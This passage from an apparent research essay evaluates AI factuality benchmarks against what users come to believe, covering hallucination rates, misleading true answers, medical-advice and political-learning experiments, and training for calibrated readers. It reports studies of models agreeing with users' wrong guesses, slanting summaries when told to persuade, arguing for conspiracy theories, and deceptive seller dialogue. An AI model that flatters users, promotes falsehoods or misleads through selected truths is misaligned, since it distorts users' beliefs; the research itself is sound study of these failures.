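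Web search lowered the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0 to 30.2 per cent and that of GPT-5.2-thinking from 53.8 to 38.2 per cent. Search mainly reduced faulty references. On research questions, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate of faulty references fell from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent, but with search the cited source still failed to support the claim 51.6 per cent of the time. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a first response appeared again later in the conversation.

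Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The rates also overstate the number of false beliefs readers would form, because a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. On Goldman's measures, a reader who believes such a claim still gains a true belief, though the bad citation makes the claim harder to check.

A developer can also measure errors in conversations with real users. OpenAI published these figures for ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing switched on, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025:

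| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column lets readers compare the correct claims a user loses with the wrong claims a user avoids. If the percentages are shares of all claims, GPT-4o made about 1.0 wrong claims per response and GPT-5-main about 0.6. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5-main therefore avoided 0.4 of a wrong claim per response but lost 0.9 of a correct one. With an error penalty of 1, GPT-4o scores slightly higher. GPT-5-main is better if errors are more than about two and a half times as bad as correct claims are good, or if the missing claims were padding. Its much lower rate of major errors also counts in its favour.

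OpenAI has since compared two models on harder conversations, which had been flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3 per cent fewer inaccurate claims in them than GPT-5.3 Instant, Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. If the flagged errors were the older model's, the comparison favours the newer one, just as filtering questions by one model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT in August 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6* (2026).

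### When every sentence is true

A long answer can contain a false claim or omit a truth that the reader needed. It can also lead the reader to a false conclusion through a selection of true claims.

Suppose somebody asks whether a new tablet prevents migraines, and a chatbot answers: "Researchers gave the tablet to 600 adults for twelve weeks. By the end, they were having half as many migraines as before. Serious side effects were rare. People take the tablet once a day." Every sentence is true, and most readers would conclude that the tablet works. But the answer omits another result in the trial report, which is that people who took dummy tablets improved just as much, so the trial gives no reason to think that the tablet works.

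The answer contains five claims, and these are the results it would get:

| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 100% | The report supports all five claims |
| F1@K with K = 5 | 1.00 | Five supported claims meet the target |
| F1@K with K = 10 | 0.67 | The answer is too short |
| Share of a list of six facts covered | 83% | The dummy-tablet result is missing |
| FACTS Grounding | Probably accurate | The report supports every claim, and the answer addresses the question |
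| FACTS Multimodal's rule | Inaccurate, if the dummy-tablet result is an essential fact | The answer leaves out an essential fact |
| HalluHard (with the report cited) | No hallucinations | The report exists and supports every claim |
| OpenAI's traffic measure | No wrong claims | All five claims are correct |

Only the measures with a list of required facts penalize the answer for its actual fault. F1@K with a target of 10 gives it a lower score because it is too short, and adding five more harmless details about the trial would restore a perfect score.

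Weighting the list by importance helps less than one might expect. Suppose the results for the real tablet and the dummy have a weight of 1 each, and the other four facts 0.25 each. The misleading answer then scores 2 out of 3. An answer that gave only the two results would score the same, but its reader would reach the right conclusion.

In Goldman's framework, the problem is the choice of question. The user wanted to know whether the tablet works. A user who starts with no opinion and ends up 90 per cent sure that it does, when it doesn't, falls from a V-value of 0.5 to 0.1 on that question. A claim-by-claim score counts only the five true beliefs about the trial, which answer questions the user didn't ask.

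Full Fact found that several chatbots left out a necessary caveat, presenting one UK nation's rules as if they covered all four. For example, an answer saying that the National Health Service charges adults for each prescription item would be broadly right for England but wrong for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, where prescriptions are free. A checker will support the claim if it finds a web page about England and reject it if it finds one about Scotland.

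The same sentence could therefore count as a false claim about the UK or as a true claim about England that lacks a caveat. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking long research reports, reduces this ambiguity by having the checker read each sentence together with the report it came from. This context can settle what a sentence means, but it doesn't supply a caveat that the whole report lacks.

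*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examined headlines and images that give a misleading impression of news stories, and found that missing background was by far the most common cause. Adding the missing background or conditions often prevented the wrong inference.

The order in which an answer presents events can mislead even when nothing is left out. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, split summaries of books and television episodes into events and had a language model retell them in a different order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, and she later leaves him and goes out with John. The reordered version suggests that her outing with John provoked the violence.

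The researchers then tested whether automatic evaluators gave honest summaries higher scores than reordered ones. On their measure, 100 means that an evaluator always does and 50 means that it does no better than chance. FActScore got 50.45. The same language model scored 64.23 when it read each text as a whole, so even the best evaluator they tested missed many of the distortions. (Some reordered texts may state the false order outright, in which case splitting the text into events removes the false claim before anybody can check it.)

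Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, studied how a model summarises facts when it is given a reason to persuade. They wrote 160 scenarios in which somebody faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and gave the model three facts in favour and three against. The model first wrote a neutral summary, then another in the role of, for example, an adviser whose employer wants more people to buy.

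The 12 model configurations tested put favourable facts earlier and described them more warmly, or softened the unfavourable ones. A maximum cost of $8,900, for instance, might become "just $8,900". The models hardly ever dropped unfavourable facts, and the largest shift in selection was equivalent to about one fact in every 11 summaries. These summaries would therefore score almost perfectly on a measure of omission.

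JANUS compares a model's two summaries with each other, so it would miss a fault that appears in both. If a model left out the dummy-tablet result even when it was supposed to be neutral, the omission would not change its selection score.

### The case for checking single claims

Defenders of claim-by-claim scoring can reply that people and programs can check single claims consistently and in large numbers, which is hard to do with overall impressions. In Min and colleagues' study, two annotators who checked the same biographies agreed on between 88 and 96 per cent of claims, depending on which system had written the biographies. An automatic version estimated the scores with an error of less than 2 per cent, and Min and colleagues used it on 6,500 responses that would have cost $26,000, or $4 each, to check by hand.

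The method also shows a developer which claim is wrong. *EAVer* (2026) refines it by training a model to split a response into claims, group them by subject and search the web only for groups that contain a claim the model is unsure about.

Omissions are harder to check because someone must first decide what belongs in the answer. Dejl and colleagues consider it practically impossible to identify a definite set of facts that a response should contain. They instead measure how much of a chosen collection of documents the response covers, so whoever chooses the documents decides what belongs. Grading whole responses is also unreliable. The two language models that judge FACTS Grounding matched human verdicts on 76 and 72 per cent of 320 test responses, while a judge that passed every response would have matched about 79 per cent.

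However, the consistency holds only within a single method. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues scored GPT-4o on FactBench prompts, it got 57 per cent with FActScore, 67 with SAFE, 76 with their own method and 87 with Factcheck-GPT. One reason is that the programs use different evidence. SAFE, for example, uses only the snippets in search results, so it may reject a true claim whose support is deep in a document. In a small test by Fan and colleagues, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 82 per cent of judgements about whether a source supported a claim, compared with 88 per cent for the team's own judge, which uses full texts.

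The defenders' other argument is that false claims do more damage than misleading truths. *MisleadQA* (2026) provides some evidence for this from language models. It added a misleading statement to questions that six models could answer correctly on their own. False statements led the models to the wrong answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for true statements that didn't apply to the case in question, much like an English rule given to somebody in Scotland. If human readers react similarly, misleading truths would have to be about two and a half times as common as false claims to cause as many false conclusions. Claim-by-claim scores count only the false claims, so they can't show whether misleading truths are that common.

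## From accurate answers to accurate beliefs

Benchmark scores can estimate veritistic value only if a model's answers are a good stand-in for its users' beliefs. Several large experiments now make it possible to check whether they are.

### Adding up the change in belief

Suppose a user has a degree of belief b in the true answer before asking a model. Uptake runs from 0, if the user ignores the model, to 1, if the user becomes certain of its answer. A correct answer raises the user's V-value by uptake × (1 − b), because belief in the true answer can rise by at most 1 − b. A wrong answer lowers it by uptake × b, because that belief can fall by at most b.

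Let p be the model's chance of being right and q its chance of being wrong, with abstentions making up the rest. If u₁ is the uptake of correct answers and u₂ the uptake of wrong ones, the expected result is:

change in V-value = p × u₁ × (1 − b) − q × u₂ × b

For example, a user gives the true answer a probability of 40 per cent. The model is right 80 per cent of the time and wrong 20 per cent of the time, and the user moves halfway towards anything it says. The expected change is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the user's V-value rises on average from 0.40 to 0.60. (The formula ignores whatever a user learns elsewhere after an abstention.)

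The net score and accuracy are special cases of this sum. If users believe every answer completely and start at 0.5, the change is (p − q)/2, or half the net score. If they start close to zero, as they would with a stranger's birthday, the change is close to p, which is accuracy. Choosing between the two scores therefore involves an assumption about what users believed before they asked.

The sum also implies an error penalty for each user:

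L = (b × u₂)/((1 − b) × u₁)

If uptake is the same for right and wrong answers, the penalty is 1 for a user who initially gives the truth a probability of 0.5, but 9 for a user who starts at 0.9. People who are already mostly right have little to gain from a source and a lot to lose.

### When the more accurate model does less good

Model A gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right and 20 wrong, and states every answer confidently. Its users move their beliefs 90 per cent of the way towards every answer. Model B gets 70 right and 30 wrong, but it marks most of its doubtful answers as guesses. Its users move their beliefs 90 per cent of the way towards its correct answers and 20 per cent of the way towards its wrong ones.

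| User's initial belief in the truth | Average change with model A | Average change with model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.54 | +0.49 |
| 0.5 | +0.27 | +0.29 |
| 0.7 | +0.09 | +0.15 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | +0.01 |

Model A has higher accuracy and a higher net score, but model B does more good for anyone whose initial belief in the truth is above about 0.43. Users who start at 0.9 would be better off not asking model A.

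Model B's advantage depends on hedging its wrong answers and not its correct ones. If its caution also lowered users' uptake of its correct answers from 0.9 to 0.8, users who start at 0.5 would gain 0.25 from model B and 0.27 from model A.

A benchmark supplies p and q, and only for questions its designers have worded. To work out the benefit to a user, an evaluator would also need the following:

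| Missing information | Place in the sum | Why a benchmark lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| What the user believed before | b | The questions come from designers, who already know the answers |
| How far the user trusts each answer | u₁ and u₂ | A grader compares the answer with a reference and never has to rely on it |
| How the user would put the question | p and q | Every model gets the same complete, carefully worded question |
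| What the user would have learned from another source | Subtracted from the total | The score compares models only with one another |

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Model B's users do well because they believe its correct answers more than its wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can do this with real models. They showed each of 301 Americans answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered quiz questions.

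The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, using the probabilities it assigned to possible responses. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer would have a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
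| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal signals distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but little of this information reached the participants, who did only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Participants trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They also, sensibly, put less trust in explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' trust followed the model's accuracy more closely.

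The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve in those cases, probably because they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. V-value would still rise somewhat, since a person who becomes less sure of a falsehood moves closer to the truth even without knowing what it is.

Better wording can convey only the information in the model's own confidence. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are still overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who knew exactly how confident a model was would therefore still trust too many of its answers to hard questions.

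People might instead learn from experience which models to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two options, and then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that it was right every time, half of the time or never. They used the final conversation to see how much the assistant's record mattered.

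When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong did so 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the accurate assistant and 48 per cent for the inaccurate one, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

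Trust tended to start high and fall only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. Arguing for the truth gave an assistant an advantage only when people had been very confident in their original answer. In the fourth experiment, participants followed the language model more often than a human adviser (83 per cent versus 65 per cent).

An assistant instructed to defend one answer is probably more insistent than an ordinary chatbot, so these percentages may not apply to everyday use. But feedback has a large effect, and people seldom get any when they ask about a historical date or a drug's side effects. In such cases, how often people accept a model's answers may depend little on its accuracy.

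A general increase or decrease in trust would not solve the problem. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used a chatbot to search for information. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Greater trust raises both u₁ and u₂, and whether that helps depends on the model's accuracy and on what the user believed before.

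### Putting the question

The participants in these experiments received answers to questions that researchers had written. But someone who feels ill has to decide what to tell a chatbot, and may leave out the most important symptom.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this with 1,298 British adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each giving a person's symptoms, medical history and some irrelevant details. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants had to name the relevant conditions and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

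The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group did better than these users, with 1.76 times their odds of success. (If a third of the users had succeeded, about 47 per cent of the control group would have.) The models alone chose the right next step 56.3 per cent of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time and did not differ significantly from the control group.

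The transcripts show where much of the information was lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the user at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second has to do with how people asked their questions and how the models handled them. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that lacked necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

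The fall from the second row to the third occurred because participants failed to adopt the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct. Participants' final lists were hardly better, at 39 per cent, so people were poor at picking out the correct suggestions.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether ordinary tests could have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on a topic while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded.

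Simulated patients were not much better as a guide to how real people would do. When GPT-4o played each participant, it named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. The scenarios that were difficult for it also differed from those that were difficult for real people.

The ranking of the three models changed as well. Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions when tested alone but mentioned them most often in conversations with users. Even so, its users named the fewest on average. These differences are small enough to be partly due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence of a gap between models and users than of which model people should choose.

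The results of this experiment may not generalise far. The participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill. The scoring did not penalise wrong suggestions, so they had no reason to leave out a condition they doubted. The models date from 2024, and a newer one that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, might lose much less information. But a test that supplies the whole scenario would not measure how well a model asks about missing symptoms.

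### Users who already have a view

Benchmark questions are neutral, but people often say what they think when they ask something, and this may change a model's answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues on seven families of models. When a user wrote something like "I believe the answer is X" and X was wrong, the models agreed 63.7 per cent of the time on average.

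So p can depend on b. Users who hold a false belief most need a correct answer, but they may be less likely to get one than the benchmark score suggests.

Batista and Griffiths argue that agreeable answers can mislead people even when they are entirely true. Suppose a user is trying to discover a rule about sets of three numbers and knows that 2-4-6 fits it. The user is 70 per cent sure that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and 30 per cent sure that it is "any even numbers", which is correct. Suppose also that one in five random sets of even numbers rises by two.

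An unbiased chatbot would choose its next example at random from the sets that fit the true rule. Four times out of five, the example would not rise by two, and the user would learn that the narrower rule is false. Otherwise, the user's belief in the narrower rule would rise to 0.92. On average, belief in the true rule would rise from 0.30 to about 0.82.

An agreeable chatbot would choose an example that fits whichever rule the user suggested. If the user suggests each rule with a probability equal to their confidence in it, the example will rise by two 76 per cent of the time, and each time the user will become 92 per cent sure of the false rule. In the other 24 per cent of cases, the user will learn the truth. The average belief in the truth is then 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.08, or 0.30, the same as at the start.

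The user in this example reasons correctly, but from one false assumption, that the chatbot chose its examples independently of the user's guess. Most such users end up more certain and further from the truth.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The true rule was "all three numbers must be even". Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule and said how sure they were, then saw another example from the chatbot.

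| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Show random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version was told to be enthusiastic and make users feel clever, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule. Users of the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses, and also became more confident.

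Random examples did not lead most people to the truth either, but they made people much less sure of their guesses. Under Goldman's three-state scheme, replacing a false belief with no opinion would earn half a point. The comparison is weakened because 16 per cent of the people who saw random examples left before giving a final rating, while only 2 per cent of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses did. The task was also abstract, with nothing at stake.

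Models can fail in the opposite way, by correcting users who only want their beliefs tracked. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can separate belief from fact in *Belief in the Machine*. In one task, a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false.

Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that the published version of the study covered 24 models. GPT-4o gave the right answer for 98.2 per cent of true beliefs but only 64.4 per cent of false ones. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. The models did much better when the false belief belonged to a third person, such as James or Mary.

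Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, found that much of this happens because models misunderstand the task. They tested ten open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models often checked whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 48 to 81 per cent, averaged over four common phrases such as "I think".

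A veritist might not mind this failure much, because someone with a false belief is usually better off with a correction than with an acknowledgement. The original study's senior author, James Zou, gives the example of a tutor who has to recognise a student's confusion to be able to help. His example is plausible, but neither study measured the effect on users' beliefs. They show that a model can answer factual questions correctly and still be wrong about b, but not how much this harms users.

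### Persuasion in both directions

Whether people believe a model also depends on how it argues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue. The researchers told the models to persuade people using one of eight strategies, then had an automated checker rate 466,769 of the models' claims.

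The most effective strategy, providing a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

The checker rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies. A change in OpenAI's training between two versions of the same model made the later version 3.5 points more persuasive and about 13 points less accurate.

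False claims were probably a by-product of this style rather than what made it persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, whether or not it was true, which would raise both u₁ and u₂.

Counting claims could hide the problem. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model and method would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations would therefore contain about seven times as many errors. They would still have a higher total with an error penalty of 1, because they would also contain many more true claims.

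These results concern opinions on policy, which often are neither true nor false, so they don't translate directly into V-value. But they show that a benchmark's format can understate uptake, since a conversation was between 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. About 40 per cent of a conversation's effect remained a month later, so the change in a user's beliefs also depends on when someone measures it.

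Conspiracy theories are better suited to the sum because most are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of these theories as false. Each participant then discussed their theory with a model that argued for or against it.

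In the first study, extra training had removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the model argued against the theory, belief in it fell by 12.1 points, from 55 on a 100-point scale. If the theory is false, V-value rises from 0.45 to 0.57. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points. The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

The standard GPT-4o was just as willing to argue for conspiracies, and about as persuasive. In a third study, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The last column of this table gives the share of conversations in which a model would have to argue against a false theory for the average user to end up closer to the truth:

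| Model | Belief lowered by arguing against | Belief raised by arguing for | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | 53% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 48% |
| Standard GPT-4o told to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 | 29% |

The instruction reduced the harmful effect by about two-thirds and kept most of the helpful effect. The share of pro-conspiracy claims that were plainly false fell from 23 to 6 per cent. In this experiment, more accurate claims led to more accurate beliefs. Some of the harmful effect remained, since a model can still mislead people by selecting which truths to tell.

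Other evidence in the same paper is encouraging. In the first study, participants who had a conversation arguing for a theory then had a second one correcting the false claims, and their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. Arguing against a theory was also more likely than arguing for one to change somebody's belief by 40 points or more. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies.

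However, people in the first two studies rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative than the honest version, and its arguments as better. Trust in AI also rose slightly more after those conversations.

### Chatbots compared with other sources

The conspiracy experiments instructed models to argue for a side. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a situation closer to ordinary use. The researchers first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election and found that about 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for political information relevant to their choice.

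In one experiment, 1,147 people rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They then researched two of the four topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and rated the statements again.

Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones by almost the same amount in both groups. The estimated difference between them was 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, with a range of uncertainty from −0.09 to 0.13. The pattern held for each family of models. Chatbot users also finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the other group.

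A further experiment with 1,711 people compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions instructed to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen view. The instructions had no detectable effect on what people learned.

This seems to conflict with what Batista and Griffiths found. The tasks may explain the difference. Participants in the political experiment were looking for facts about statements they had already read, and even an agreeable model would probably have supplied some. In the number game, participants could find the rule only by seeing an example that contradicted their guess, and the chatbot rarely offered one.

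The difference from the medical experiment may have a similar cause. People who have just read a statement about immigration know what to ask, while people with a list of symptoms may not know which ones matter.

Two other studies also favour chatbots. In Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning*, Americans researched crime rates or vaccine safety. Those who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help and, on the whole, about as much as people who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official guide to California's November 2024 referendums. Voters who used it could answer in-depth questions better than those who used an ordinary digital version of the guide, and were less overconfident.

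How much a chatbot appears to help depends on what it is compared with. Luettgau and colleagues' participants learned something from talking to one, but for those who would otherwise have used a search engine, the switch saved a couple of minutes and had almost no other benefit. In the medical experiment, the switch made people worse at naming conditions. BallotBot did better than an alternative that offered the same official information, so the improvement presumably came from being able to ask questions.

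Both sides of these comparisons are also changing. Most of the chatbots that Luettgau and colleagues tested could not search the web, but current chatbots usually can. Many search engines now put an AI summary above their results, so the source a user would otherwise have consulted may soon be another language model.

### When benchmark accuracy predicts a gain

None of these experiments compares benchmark scores with changes in belief across many models, so nobody can give a single figure for how well the scores predict those changes. The experiments do indicate when the prediction is likely to be good.

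A model's accuracy best predicts its users' accuracy when the users know little about the subject, see a complete answer to a well-worded question and have no easy way to check it. The multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues met these conditions. Participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time, and their accuracy was close to the model's. They got 51 per cent of the questions right with GPT-3.5's help, and the model alone got 52 per cent right. With PaLM 2, the figures were 45 and 47 per cent.

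Comparisons between models need weaker conditions. If one model gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than another, and users trust the two equally, it does more good on average whatever the users believed before, because a higher p and a lower q both increase the sum.

Many real comparisons are less clear. On Artificial Analysis's benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also more wrong ones. If users accept both models' answers equally readily, Fable helps more only when users initially give the true answer a probability below about 36 per cent. Fable would therefore suit people who have no idea of the answer to a question with many possible answers, while Carbon would be better for people checking something they are already fairly sure of.

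Benchmark accuracy is a much poorer guide to the accuracy of users' beliefs when users have to describe their own problem, start with a firm view, or have to choose among several answers from the model. In these cases, most of the possible improvement may come from things the benchmark doesn't measure.

In the medical experiment, a perfectly accurate model would have raised users' success rate by only about 2 percentage points if the losses at each stage had stayed in proportion. Their success rate would have roughly doubled if they had kept every correct suggestion the existing models gave them.

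## Scoring what users come to believe

Researchers can also measure users' beliefs directly instead of inferring them from a model's answers. The experiments on medical advice and politics did part of this, but the researchers chose the questions. A full evaluation would start with the questions users want answered.

### A direct veritistic evaluation

An evaluator could proceed like this:

1. Ask a sample of users for questions they currently want answered, and keep the ones that experts can settle.
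2. Before the users look anything up, ask them to divide 100 per cent among the answers they consider possible.
3. Randomly give each user either the model or another source, such as a search engine.
4. Ask for the percentages again afterwards.
5. Have experts establish the true answers without knowing who used which source.
6. Score both sets of percentages with a proper scoring rule, average the improvement over all users, and subtract the average improvement in the comparison group.

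A best guess and a confidence level would not be enough for step 2, because a user who wrote "Paris, 0 per cent sure" and was wrong would have given a perfectly accurate confidence level without knowing the answer.

Suppose the questions are all yes-or-no and the users start with no opinion. The results might look like this:

| Source | Mean Brier penalty before | Mean Brier penalty after | Improvement | Compared with search |
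|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Search engine | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | |

Both models bring people closer to the truth, but anyone who switched from the search engine to model B would lose by it.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also argues for recording the direction and size of each change in belief, not only whether the user accepted the AI's answer. A user who goes from 55 to 95 per cent sure of a falsehood has not changed their mind, but the conversation has still done harm.

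Random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned a chatbot but not the effect of what it wrote, because the conversation also depends on the user. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned a chatbot meant to be uncivil and will probably have very different conversations with it. Knowing the effect of assignment is enough for a buyer choosing between models, but a developer who wants to know which of a model's habits helped its users would need further experiments.

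### Training on readers' forecasts

The closest existing work to such an evaluation is *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), which defines a model's text as calibrated if it enables readers to make calibrated forecasts. In its setup, someone asks for a paragraph on a topic, reads it, and is later asked a related question, for which they assign probabilities to the possible answers.

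Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. First they sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model summarise them, with confidence levels that reflected how often each claim appeared. They trained the small model to imitate these summaries. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the reward was the logarithm of the probability that a reader gave to the true answer. (A program trained to imitate readers supplied the forecasts, because asking people every time would have been too slow.)

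One test question was what Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented the car muffler, also invented for guns. The answer is the silencer. Band and colleagues had trained one version of their model only to be correct, and it credited Maxim with a machine gun. The version trained on forecasts gave the silencer a 25 per cent chance and split the rest between two wrong answers. A benchmark that scores only the most likely answer would mark both versions wrong. But a reader who adopted the second version's probabilities would have a V-value of 0.25, compared with 0 for a reader who believed the first.

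Readers were much better calibrated with the forecast-trained model than with the correctness-trained one, and at least as accurate. This held for human readers on quiz questions and for simulated readers on science questions of a kind the model had not trained on. Band and colleagues did not use the logarithmic score in their evaluation, because a single reader who assigns the true answer zero probability makes the average penalty infinite. The Brier score would be more practical for scoring real users.

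Band and colleagues' method still leaves out much of what a veritist wants to know. The questions came from existing quiz and exam sets. Readers were also told to ignore their prior knowledge, so the experiment measured how good a forecast the text supports rather than how much they gained from it. A reader who follows that instruction also can't reject a claim they know to be false.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on whether a listener would accept their answers. The training treats accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one as equally good. Rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst of all. Five people then judged answers to about 80 quiz questions that they did not know the answers to. The last row of this table applies Goldman's three-state scheme, with a rejected answer counted as no opinion:

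| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Mean value | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The number of false beliefs fell by almost half, and only one true belief was lost. But the training scheme would give full marks to a model that was always wrong and always sounded unsure, even though its listeners would learn nothing, whereas Goldman's scheme would give it 0.5.

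Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, do record the listener's beliefs before and after the dialogue, although the listener is another language model. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the change in the listener's total distance from the truth across the relevant facts, divided by the number of messages the speaker sent. For a single fact, the change in distance is Goldman's change in V-value with the sign reversed. If a house has no garage and the seller raises the buyer's belief in one from 0.5 to 0.9, the distance grows by 0.4 and V-value falls by 0.4. The division is questionable, because a seller who does the same damage in ten messages instead of five gets half the score.

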